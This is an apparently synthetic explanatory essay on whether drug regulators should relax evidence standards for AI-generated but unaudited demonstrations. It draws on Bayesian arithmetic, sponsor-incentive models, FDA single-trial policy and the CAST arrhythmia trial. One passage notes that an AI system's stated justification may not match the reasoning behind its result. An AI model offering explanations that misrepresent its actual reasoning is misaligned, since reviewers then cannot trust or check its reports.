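# Should evidential standards relax when AI produces compelling but unaudited demonstrations?

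## What an evidential standard does and what makes a demonstration unaudited

An evidential standard is the kind and amount of evidence that an institution requires before it approves, admits or acts on a claim. Drug regulators apply one to new medicines, and courts apply one to expert testimony. Institutions developed these standards for evidence that people produced and other people could check. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce large numbers of scientific and technical results, some of them very good, and many reach decision-makers before anyone independent has examined the data, method or reasoning behind them. A result offered as proof without that independent check, or audit, is an unaudited demonstration. The dispute is over whether institutions should require less of the older kind of evidence when the demonstration is impressive enough.

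Suppose an AI system designs a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and a company submits it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The file includes a detailed account of the mechanism, simulations on thousands of virtual patients, and a prediction that the drug will cure 70% of those who take it. No drug has ever changed the course of the disease by acting on this drug's target. The company asks to skip the efficacy trial, which would test whether patients get better. It argues that the simulations have already answered that question and that patients are declining while they wait.

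The case is invented, but it is close to reality. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the legal scholar Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi use a similar Alzheimer's example, and they expect some companies to seek approval without a traditional efficacy trial. Simulated trials already exist. A Reuters report, KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026), describes a Copenhagen start-up, BioinvestGPT, that shared its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results came in and has been right on five of six. One forecast was that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would show no significant benefit, and the drug missed its goal in September 2026. That record is a decent start, though coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time. AI firms say their clients use such simulations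 to choose which drugs to take forward, which is a much more modest use than replacing a human trial.

### Two ways to be wrong

The FDA can make two mistakes with the Alzheimer's file. It can approve a drug that does not work or is not safe (a false positive, or Type I error), or it can reject one that works and is safe (a false negative, or Type II error). Delaying a good drug also counts as the second error, which *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* (2023) describes as a better drug missing approval because the data are still immature when the regulator decides. For a given body of evidence, a stricter threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time to collect. If the drug works, patients lose something by waiting, so the company has some reason to ask.

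Each mistake harms different people. People injured by a bad drug can often trace the injury to a particular approval, while most of those whom a good drug would have helped never learn that it existed. *The risks of risk aversion in drug regulation* (Eichler, Bloechl Daum and colleagues, 2013) calls the first kind of harm obvious and the second less apparent. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a piece by critics of the agency, describes AIDS patients as rare victims of delay who were organised and loud enough to pressure officials.

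There is some research on whether this lopsidedness affects decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA protects its reputation by moving cautiously when approving a harmful drug would badly damage it. He also found shorter review times for diseases with wealthier advocacy groups and more media coverage. But Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 empirical studies of such influences since 1990. More than half came from two research programmes, and most measured how quickly the agency decided, which is weak evidence of how well it decided.

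Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, argues that caution kills. Pearce relies on the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1973 that a US law requiring proof of efficacy had sharply slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, and on Wardell's 1974 account of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited years for medicines already on sale in Europe. Pearce also claims that for every life saved by keeping bad drugs out, thousands of people die for lack of good ones, which goes well beyond those findings. Moreover, the lack of a drug causes deaths only if the drug works, and for a drug like the one in the Alzheimer's file, people would need the efficacy trial to find out whether it does.

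### What a controlled trial rules out

If the company had instead given its drug to 200 patients and most of their families had reported an improvement, the drug might still be useless. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), federal regulations require a study to separate the drug's effect from other influences, including spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

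In a randomised controlled trial, one group gets the drug and a control group gets a placebo or the usual treatment, so the natural ups and downs of the disease appear in both. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking what, so their hopes and expectations affect both groups equally. If the groups still end up different, the cause is either the drug or chance, and the statistical analysis limits how often chance alone will be mistaken for an effect. This procedure doesn't require anyone to know how the drug works.

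Companies reach such a trial in steps. The figures below come from *Step 3* of the FDA's public guide to drug development, the part that covers research in people.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable doses, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | More on safety; how to design phase 3 | About 33% |
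| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether patients benefit; rarer and longer-term harms | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column together gives the share of drugs entering phase 1 that win approval, which is six or seven in every hundred. Reuters puts the share of candidates that win approval at around 12%. On either figure, most drugs that looked good enough to try in people fail. A pivotal trial is the phase 3 trial that a request for approval mainly rests on. The FDA long expected two, but draft guidance from June 2026 makes one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default.

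A trial also needs an endpoint, which is what it measures. A clinical endpoint is an outcome that patients experience, such as survival, a stroke or a fracture. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) describes such outcomes as reflecting how a person "feels, functions or survives". A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory value, scan or other measure that researchers use instead because they expect it to predict the clinical endpoint. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can allow a drug onto the market based on a surrogate endpoint, and the company then tests for benefit.

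### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Before 1938, an American company could sell a drug without testing it. In 1937, one firm dissolved sulfanilamide, a useful anti-infective, in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The firm checked the mixture's taste and colour but not its toxicity, and reports of deaths began within days of the launch. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring proof of safety before sale. The new law did not explicitly require that a drug work. If the FDA failed to act on an application within 60 days, the application took effect automatically.

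In September 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative sold in over 40 countries and also given for morning sickness. The reviewer was Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency about a month before. The agency's historian, John Swann, tells the story in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kelsey thought the clinical evidence was closer to testimonial than to rigorous data, and sent the file back as incomplete. After a British journal report linked the drug to nerve damage in early 1961, she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, partly because of her wartime research on drugs crossing the placenta. The company complained to her superior, who backed her. Late that year a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced clusters of severe limb defects in newborns to thalidomide. Swann puts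 the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases, while *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives more than 10,000.

The United States had 17, about ten of them from pills the company had handed out for what it called clinical investigation. More than 1,000 doctors had the drug, rather than the few dozen the FDA had assumed, and they gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant.

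The law that followed grew out of hearings on drug prices that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding since 1959. At one of them, a former company executive remarked that some of the industry's products did not work. Kefauver's bill had stalled until he and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post* in July 1962. Congress passed it unanimously that October. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), manufacturers now had to prove effectiveness with adequate and well-controlled studies, and the agency had to approve a drug before it could be sold. The statute's term for this proof is "substantial evidence", which in practice came to mean randomised, double-blind trials.

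Thalidomide is therefore an awkward argument for efficacy trials, though people often use it as one. As far as anyone could tell, the drug worked as a sedative. It was unsafe, and Kelsey held it back under the 1938 safety law. A trial of whether it helped people sleep could easily have missed the harm to unborn children. The episode better supports giving reviewers the authority to say that a persuasive file is not yet evidence, and giving regulators a way to see what a company is actually doing with its drug. The 1962 law also strengthened this oversight of companies, through closer monitoring of clinical investigations and more access to company records. The case for efficacy trials rests more on the executive's remark.

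### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

Kelsey's distinction between a persuasive file and good evidence has an exact form. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the prior probability, which is how likely the claim was before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

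If one in ten drugs like the Alzheimer's candidate works, which is near the industry's overall record, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A good trial might give a positive result for 90% of drugs that work and 2.5% of drugs that do not. The 2.5% is the false positive rate, set here at the level the FDA commonly uses. The likelihood ratio is then 90 ÷ 2.5, or 36. A positive trial turns odds of 1 to 9 into 36 to 9, so the drug has an 80% chance of working.

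Suppose instead that the evidence is the AI system's file, and that the system can produce an equally compelling mechanism and simulation for 90% of drugs that work and 60% of drugs that don't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds that the drug works go from 1:9 to 1:6, and the probability rises from 10% to about 14%. The 60% is made up, but the file's value as evidence depends on the real figure, because a reader sees the same polished document whether or not the drug works. When a demonstration is unaudited, nobody outside the company has measured that figure.

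The prior matters as well. If only one drug in a hundred of this type works, the same positive trial leaves about a 27% chance that the drug works. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA warns in its draft guidance that the usual 2.5% significance level may not be strict enough for a single trial when the drug was unlikely to work in the first place.

Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces do not share their errors. In the Alzheimer's file, the mechanism, the simulations and the cure rate all come from one model. If the biology in that model is wrong, all three are probably wrong together, so they count as roughly one confirmation rather than three.

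### Three situations that "unaudited" covers

Sometimes a result is unaudited only because nobody has got round to checking it, though the data are available and a competent person could go through them in a few weeks. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) starts from this problem, that AI produces results faster than people can examine them. More reviewers and more time would help, and the paper also proposes giving priority to the findings whose failure would do the most harm. It would also let researchers put off understanding a result when a faster answer could save many lives, provided that the stakes are exceptional, those affected or their representatives decide democratically, the researchers disclose the decision, and the result gets priority for later study. This is a real concession to speed, but a smaller one than letting researchers skip testing the result.

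In other cases, outsiders could do the check, but the owner denies them access. The Alzheimer's company might treat its training data and failed simulations as trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers AI developers' claims about the safety and security of their own systems, reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When assessors see more, the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what they publish. Adding reviewers won't help without access, which a regulator can make a condition of approval.

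The hardest case is a result that no human can check, even with access to every file and unlimited time. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares it to chess, where the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine prefers a move, and forecasts scientific models that predict experiments very accurately but that no human can understand. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) gives three reasons why peer reviewers cannot properly judge an AI system's justifications. One, that the output exceeds reviewers' capacity, is the backlog again, which money would ease. The other two belong to this case, because hiring more reviewers would not fix them: the written justification may not match the reasoning that produced the result, and some AI failures leave no trace that present tools can detect.

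A result can sometimes be checked even when no reviewer can follow the reasoning that produced it. In mathematics, a proof checker (a program, such as Lean, that verifies every step of a formally written proof) can confirm that a proof is valid regardless of how it was found. Medicine's nearest equivalent is the randomised trial, which compares what happens to patients and needs no theory of why. A company that says its model's reasoning is beyond any reviewer may be right, but that is a reason for the FDA to insist on a trial.

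## How much proof to require before a decision

No trial can make the FDA certain about the Alzheimer's drug, so the agency has to act on some probability short of 100%. The right one depends on what each mistake would cost. Let B be the benefit of approving the drug if it works, and H the harm of approving it if it does not, both compared with keeping it off the market. If p is the probability that the drug works, approval does more good than harm on average when

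p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (B + H)

If B and H are equal, the drug has to be more likely than not to work. If B is four times H, as it might be for a fatal disease with no treatment, a 20% chance that it works is enough. For a cosmetic treatment that could damage the liver, H might be four times B, and then the FDA would want an 80% chance.

However, the formula compares approving the drug today with never approving it, when the FDA can also wait for a trial and then decide. If B is ten times H, the bar falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%, and the Alzheimer's drug would clear it on a 10% success rate before any patient had taken it. If H is one unit and B is ten, approving the drug untested is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1, or 0.1 units on average. Waiting for a trial that passes 90% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.025 × 1, or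 about 0.88 units. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay destroys nearly nine-tenths of that value. Patients with no other treatment have a good case for a lower bar, but the trial is still worth running.

### Thresholds for deadly and milder diseases

The FDA usually allows a 2.5% false positive rate whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which rate would do the least harm for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. The rate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual figure, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than current practice.

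An earlier working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), under the same title, shows where such numbers come from. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). That figure is the average severity of the adverse effects of medical treatment in US data for 2010, and they use it for every drug. They set the harm of rejecting a good drug at the severity of the disease it would have treated, which they calculate as deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by deaths plus the number of people who have the disease. They also count the harm of running the trial, because some participants take a useless drug with side effects and each extra participant delays a good drug for everyone else. Then they look for the combination of false positive rate and trial size with the lowest expected harm.

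| Disease | Severity | Best false positive rate | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

This work supports a looser standard of proof for the worst diseases, and people often cite it for that reason. But for 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is larger than a conventional one, which would need 1,345 patients per arm under the same assumptions to have a 2.5% false positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. An Alzheimer's company that followed these results would get a threshold about twice as loose as the usual one, but would have to recruit more patients.

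The results also depend on Montazerhodjat and Lo's generous assumption that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If only one in ten does, and the pancreatic cancer trial keeps the same number of patients, the best false positive rate drops from about 28% to between 8% and 9%. That is still well above 2.5%, so their main point about pancreatic cancer holds.

### What a positive trial is worth at different priors

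One positive result from the standard trial in the Alzheimer's example multiplied the odds by 36. Two positive results multiply the odds by 36 × 36, or 1,296, if the trials' errors are independent. The last column below shows a single trial with the same power (a 90% chance of passing a drug that works) and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The false positive rates here are one-sided, so they count only flukes in the drug's favour.

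| Probability before testing | One positive trial | Two positive trials | One positive trial at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 93% | 65% |
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% | 95% |
| 30% | 94% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

If a drug has a 50% prior probability of working, the second trial adds less than three percentage points to that probability after a successful first trial. At a 10% prior, it cuts the chance of having approved a useless drug from one in five to less than one in a hundred. People who disagree about whether a second trial is wasteful may therefore be disagreeing about the prior. According to the FDA's public figures, 25–30% of drugs that enter phase 3 get through it, which suggests that a typical drug's prior at the start of its pivotal trial is closer to 30% than 10%. That estimate can't be assumed for a drug that has skipped the earlier phases, and whether design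 by AI raises the prior is an empirical question.

A company could get most of the protection of two trials from one larger trial. Matching two standard trials on both the false positive rate (0.025², or 0.0625%) and the chance that a good drug passes (0.9², or 81%) would take about 60% more patients than one standard trial, whereas running a second trial takes 100% more. But the larger trial would not protect against a flaw in the trial itself, such as a badly chosen control group or an endpoint that patients can influence once they guess which treatment they are on. More patients would make the result more precise without correcting the flaw. An exact copy of the trial would have the same weakness. FDA's 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, notes that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than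 two identical ones, because an unnoticed flaw is less likely to affect both.

### The sponsor's bet

The prior depends on companies as well as drugs, because companies decide what to test, and they base that decision partly on what it takes to pass. The analysis so far has treated the prior as a fact about drugs alone.

Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless. A trial costs C, approval would bring in a profit of R, and a useless drug passes with probability α, the false positive rate. On average the company makes αR − C by running the trial. It has no reason to try only if

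α ≤ C / R

so the false positive rate must be no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. The economist Aleksey Tetenov analysed drug trials along these lines in 2016, and Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, developed the idea further. Their opening example is a $10 million trial with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average and stays away. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average and applies. With 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless.

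With $1 billion at stake, a $50 million trial deters bluffing at any false positive rate up to 5%, but a $5 million trial does so only up to 0.5%. Cheaper evidence therefore calls for a stricter test, the reverse of what people usually propose when a new technology makes evidence cheap. If the Alzheimer's company could submit a $50,000 simulation in place of a trial, the simulation would have to pass no more than one useless drug in 20,000. A large filing fee, or a heavy penalty for drugs that later fail, would deter the same companies, so the money doesn't have to be spent on science.

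Bates and colleagues apply the rule to three simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming phase 3 costs $50 million in total. The amounts are what a company could expect to make by testing a placebo.

| Approval rule | Chance a placebo passes | $1 billion profit | $10 billion profit | $100 billion profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
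| One trial at 0.5% | 0.5% | −$45 million | about zero | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials positive | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

They concede that the last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but point to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the agency approved after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. They deliberately assume low trial costs, because a bluffer would choose small, cheap trials. Tetenov used more typical figures and concluded that a false positive rate of up to 15% would still deter bluffing for an average drug. The rule allows looser standards where trials are expensive and markets are small, but is strict for blockbuster drugs.

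This is also the strongest reason to doubt the 28% threshold for pancreatic cancer. At that threshold, a $50 million trial would deter a company from testing a placebo only if approval were worth less than about $180 million. Bates and colleagues single out Isakov and colleagues for not considering how a looser threshold would change what companies submit. If the 28% threshold attracted many ineffective drugs, the 50% prior used to derive it would no longer be accurate.

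### Where the incentive model fails

Some of the model's simplifications make bluffing look more attractive than it is. In the version in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), buyers assume for a while that an approved drug works, so the company's profit doesn't depend on whether it does, but real insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence. Bates and colleagues add that lawsuits, lost reputation and the further checks that FDA reviewers can impose also discourage bluffing. The basic rule also treats companies as indifferent to risk. A cautious company would need a better bet than the formula implies, though a start-up with one product and little money left might accept a worse one. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the analysis to companies with different attitudes to risk.

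Companies seldom know that a drug is useless. More often they have an old candidate with a small chance of working, and Bates and colleagues describe the supply of abandoned candidates as seemingly infinite. Suppose a trial costs $50 million, approval would bring $1 billion in profit, and the false positive rate is the standard 2.5%. The cost-to-profit rule allows a rate of up to 5%, so a company that knows its drug is a placebo stays out. But a company that gives its drug a 3% chance of working should expect to make money from the trial, and only about half of such drugs that pass would work. The rule therefore sets a minimum, and keeping out drugs that are unlikely to work takes a stricter test. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies that are unsure about their own products. They find that the regulator's errors move in a predictable direction on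 either side of a critical threshold, and they checked the model against public data on drug approvals.

The model also assumes that the data are honest. Bates and colleagues state that the company has no hidden action that affects the result. This assumption is the one most likely to fail for an unaudited demonstration, because the company can then make α as high as it can without being caught, and the regulator has no figure to compare with C / R.

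Bates and colleagues would replace the pass mark with a sliding scale. The regulator would cap a company's profit at the cost of its trial multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when a drug is useless. Better evidence would raise the cap, and a company selling a placebo would on average earn back no more than the trial cost. They prove that a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of good and bad drugs can do no better than this in the worst case. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to adaptive experiments, in which researchers adjust the design as results come in. The proposal would be difficult to apply to American medicines because the FDA does not regulate prices or profits.

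### From two pivotal trials to one

US practice has been moving away from two trials for decades. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could satisfy the 1962 law. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* found that, among 273 drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017, later approvals relied on fewer pivotal trials with less rigorous designs, though the trials lasted longer. By 2020, according to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines reached the market on a single pivotal trial.

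*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) counted the studies behind each new drug from 2016 to 2024. In 2016, 59.1% of new drugs had three or more studies. In 2024, only 5.6% did, and 69.4% had one. The average number of studies per approval fell from 3.41 to 1.39. That average is less reliable than the percentages, because one diabetes drug with nine trials moved the 2023 average from 1.85 to 2.49, too big a jump if each of that year's dozens of approvals counted equally.

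Narayan and colleagues say that their study cannot show what caused the decline, and that the pandemic disrupted the middle of the period. Counting studies also doesn't show whether the newer drugs work less well, since one large trial with survival as its endpoint may be better evidence than three small ones.

The FDA formally made the change on 18 February 2026, when Marty Makary, then its commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the two put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and said the agency expects "a surge in drug development".

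If the incentive argument is right, that surge should worry them. If each trial costs $30 million and a company runs two at once, testing a placebo is profitable only when approval is worth more than $96 billion. With one trial at the usual 2.5% significance level, the threshold falls to $1.2 billion. Requiring confirmatory evidence as well should raise that threshold, by an amount that depends on how hard such evidence is to obtain for a useless drug. But many of the extra drugs in a surge will be ones companies previously thought not worth testing, and these are probably less likely to work, on average.

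Critics objected as soon as the plan leaked. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, from December 2025, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School called the plan "self disempowerment", since the FDA could already accept one trial where two were impractical. Jeff Allen, who runs the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, said that two independent trials obviously increase confidence, especially before a very large population takes the drug. Legal experts doubted whether the agency could drop the two-trial standard. Richard Pazdur, briefly the FDA's top drug regulator, later cited the policy and how the agency announced it as one of his reasons for leaving. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, complained to Al-Faruque mostly about process, saying that two officials had written a two-page article without showing what data they used or whom they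 had consulted.

Makary told STAT that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. He is right about chance errors, provided that the FDA requires the trial to be larger and to have a much lower false positive rate. He and Prasad also argued that even several trials will mislead if the control group is poor or the endpoint dubious. That is true, and it is a good reason to examine design more closely, but it doesn't make a second, differently designed trial redundant. They also replied that the FDA had approved ineffective and unsafe drugs even when two trials were the default. But the fact that two trials sometimes miss a bad drug is hardly a reason to expect one to catch more. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the factors in the article reasonable and noted that many large heart trials had essentially met the two-trial statistical criteria on their own.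 He was concerned, though, that such a short article left too much unexplained.

### The June 2026 draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance from June describes two main ways to win approval with one trial. A company can pair the trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs already on the market. Without such evidence, the single trial has to be "highly persuasive", with a broad patient population, a clinically meaningful endpoint such as death or irreversible illness, few missing data, and results that hold up across secondary endpoints and subgroups.

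The draft's treatment of the false positive rate is close to the arithmetic above. The FDA ties the acceptable rate to the prior, and may want one stricter than 2.5% where the disease or the drug's mechanism is poorly understood, as with the Alzheimer's candidate. For severe or rare diseases without good treatments, the agency may accept a rate above 2.5% after considering the consequences of both kinds of error. A separate draft on Bayesian trials, from January 2026, would let companies build those consequences into a trial's definition of success, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*. That would come close to using H / (B + H) directly. Neither draft sets thresholds by disease, as Isakov and colleagues propose, and Arnold & Porter suggest companies ask the FDA for examples.

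Under the draft, reviewers could count the same evidence twice. Early-phase results help establish the prior, and a strong prior makes the ordinary 2.5% level easier to defend. When the pivotal trial is highly persuasive, those results may also serve as the confirmatory evidence. A reviewer who raised the prior from 10% to 30% because of a phase 2 trial, and then treated that trial as independent confirmation, would be too confident. A second pivotal trial would have added new information. The FDA guards against this by requiring the single trial to be highly persuasive, so the protection depends heavily on how strictly reviewers apply that requirement.

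The draft doesn't change the statute, and reviewers can still ask for a second trial when the first has a specific weakness. But Arnold & Porter think the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for one. In late August 2026, the agency's website still listed the guidance as a draft, not for implementation, and the comment period ran until 22 September.

The factors the FDA lists for setting the significance level include the severity of the disease, the lack of other treatments and the feasibility of a larger trial. They don't include what the company paid for its evidence or what it stands to earn from approval.

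## Surrogate endpoints and the drugs that improved them but harmed patients

A strict false positive rate limits how often chance alone will produce an apparent effect on whatever a trial measures. But if the trial measures a surrogate endpoint, a drug can have a real effect on it in repeated trials and still do nothing for patients, or even kill them. Two heart drugs that American doctors gave to hundreds of thousands of people in the 1980s, encainide and flecainide, improved a surrogate endpoint but killed patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which eventually measured deaths, went ahead despite objections from doctors who thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo.

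### Why doctors expected the drugs to save lives

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts too early, often without their feeling it. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that frequent extra beats go with a fourfold higher death rate. A plausible reason was that an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic electrical state in which the heart stops pumping. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats very effectively, and patients tolerated them better than older drugs. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer describes the reasoning of the time, which was that because extra beats meant a higher risk of sudden death, drugs that suppressed them should reduce that risk.

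Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 review of trials of these drugs. The trials had measured heart rhythm, and the review found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths.

Experts disagreed about this at the time. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, in which the FDA and drug companies organised a conference to decide whether trials should measure deaths or only the suppression of extra heartbeats. Most speakers favoured suppression, and the cardiologist who led the expert panel, who had company support, prevented several attempts to debate it. The FDA accepted suppression, although several of its own staff acknowledged that it did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann assumes Holman's account is correct for the sake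 of argument and doesn't check it independently. If it is right, companies helped to arrange what doctors took to be a consensus.

The FDA approved flecainide in 1985, and encainide reached the market in 1987. The labels covered life-threatening arrhythmias, and milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefits worth the risk. They did not cover heart attack survivors without symptoms, but American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for other uses, and they prescribed these drugs to such patients. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes a large marketing campaign whose advertisements played down the known risk that the drugs could cause arrhythmias. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the drugs. *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process* (Fleming, 2005)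 gives a figure of 250,000 to 500,000 a year.

### The objection to a placebo group

Both Lauer and Fleming recall that many doctors considered a trial unethical because half the participants would go without drugs the doctors thought obviously worked. That objection would be reasonable if p, the probability that a drug works, were close to 1, since doctors would learn almost nothing from a trial and some patients would go unprotected. The doctors believed p was that high, but they had only a correlation, a plausible mechanism and a strong effect on electrocardiograms, none of which showed how many patients on the drugs died. The company with the Alzheimer's drug could make the same ethical argument with even less evidence.

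The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the trial anyway. It had already run a pilot study of 500 patients, which confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and showed no major toxicity. But the pilot was far too small to provide much evidence about the drugs' effect on deaths.

### How the trial worked

In June 1987, CAST began enrolling patients who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour with mild symptoms or none, and had somewhat weakened hearts. During a run-in period, each patient took one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) until the doctors found one that worked, meaning it cut the extra beats by at least 80%. The investigators then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

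*Preliminary report* (1989) states that by 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in and 1,727 (75%) had gone on to randomisation. All the randomised patients had responded on the surrogate endpoint, and the run-in had removed those who could not tolerate the drugs or whose arrhythmia got worse. If suppressing extra beats prevents sudden death, this group should have been especially likely to benefit.

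The investigators were confident enough to plan a one-sided test, for benefit only, at the 5% level. Before enrolment began, the independent board monitoring patient safety tightened the level to 2.5% and added an advisory boundary for harm, which DeMets and Friedman say the board did not expect to need.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y". One group had 3 sudden deaths and the other had 19. The board decided that 22 events were too few to act on and chose not to find out which group was which. The counts would have crossed the boundary for harm, but they were incomplete. Late reports raised the totals for that date to 10 and 22, which would not have crossed it. By April 1989 the trend was much stronger, and the board stopped the encainide and flecainide arms with only about 15% of the expected events recorded.

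### The deaths

The final figures for the two drugs, from 1991, cover 1,498 patients followed for ten months on average. Many summaries report 63 deaths against 26, but these totals include eight people whose hearts stopped but whom doctors revived, according to the table of causes that DeMets and Friedman reproduce. The last column below is the difference between the two rates.

| Outcome | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) | Extra per 100 on the drug |
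|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 | 26 | 4.8 |
| Deaths only | 56 | 25 | 4.1 |
| Death or arrest from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Death or arrest from other heart causes | 17 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Death from other causes | 3 | 5 | −0.3 |

For every 25 patients who took one of these drugs, about one more died within ten months than would have died on placebo. The death rate slightly more than doubled. Fleming writes that it tripled, but that is too high for deaths from all causes.

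Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia. This also meant they had little to gain from treatment. On placebo, 16 of 743 patients (2.2 per 100) had a fatal or near-fatal arrhythmia, so even a perfect drug could not have prevented more than that. The drugs instead added 3.5 fatal or near-fatal arrhythmias per 100 patients.

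Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practices. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen about one extra death or cardiac arrest in ten months, among people already at risk of both. Patients on the drugs had no more fainting, heart failure or non-fatal rhythm problems than those on placebo, so doctors had no warning from these either. Nor did they have more new heart attacks, but 11 of them died of shock after a heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. Perhaps the drugs made a heart attack harder to survive, though the mechanism was still unknown in 1991.

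Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and the early trend slightly favoured it. The investigators also added a placebo group to the two-week run-in, in which everyone had previously taken an active drug. During those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo died suddenly, and the board ended that arm too, in July 1991. Mortality in the original run-in had also seemed higher than expected, so the 1991 figures for encainide and flecainide may leave out some early deaths.

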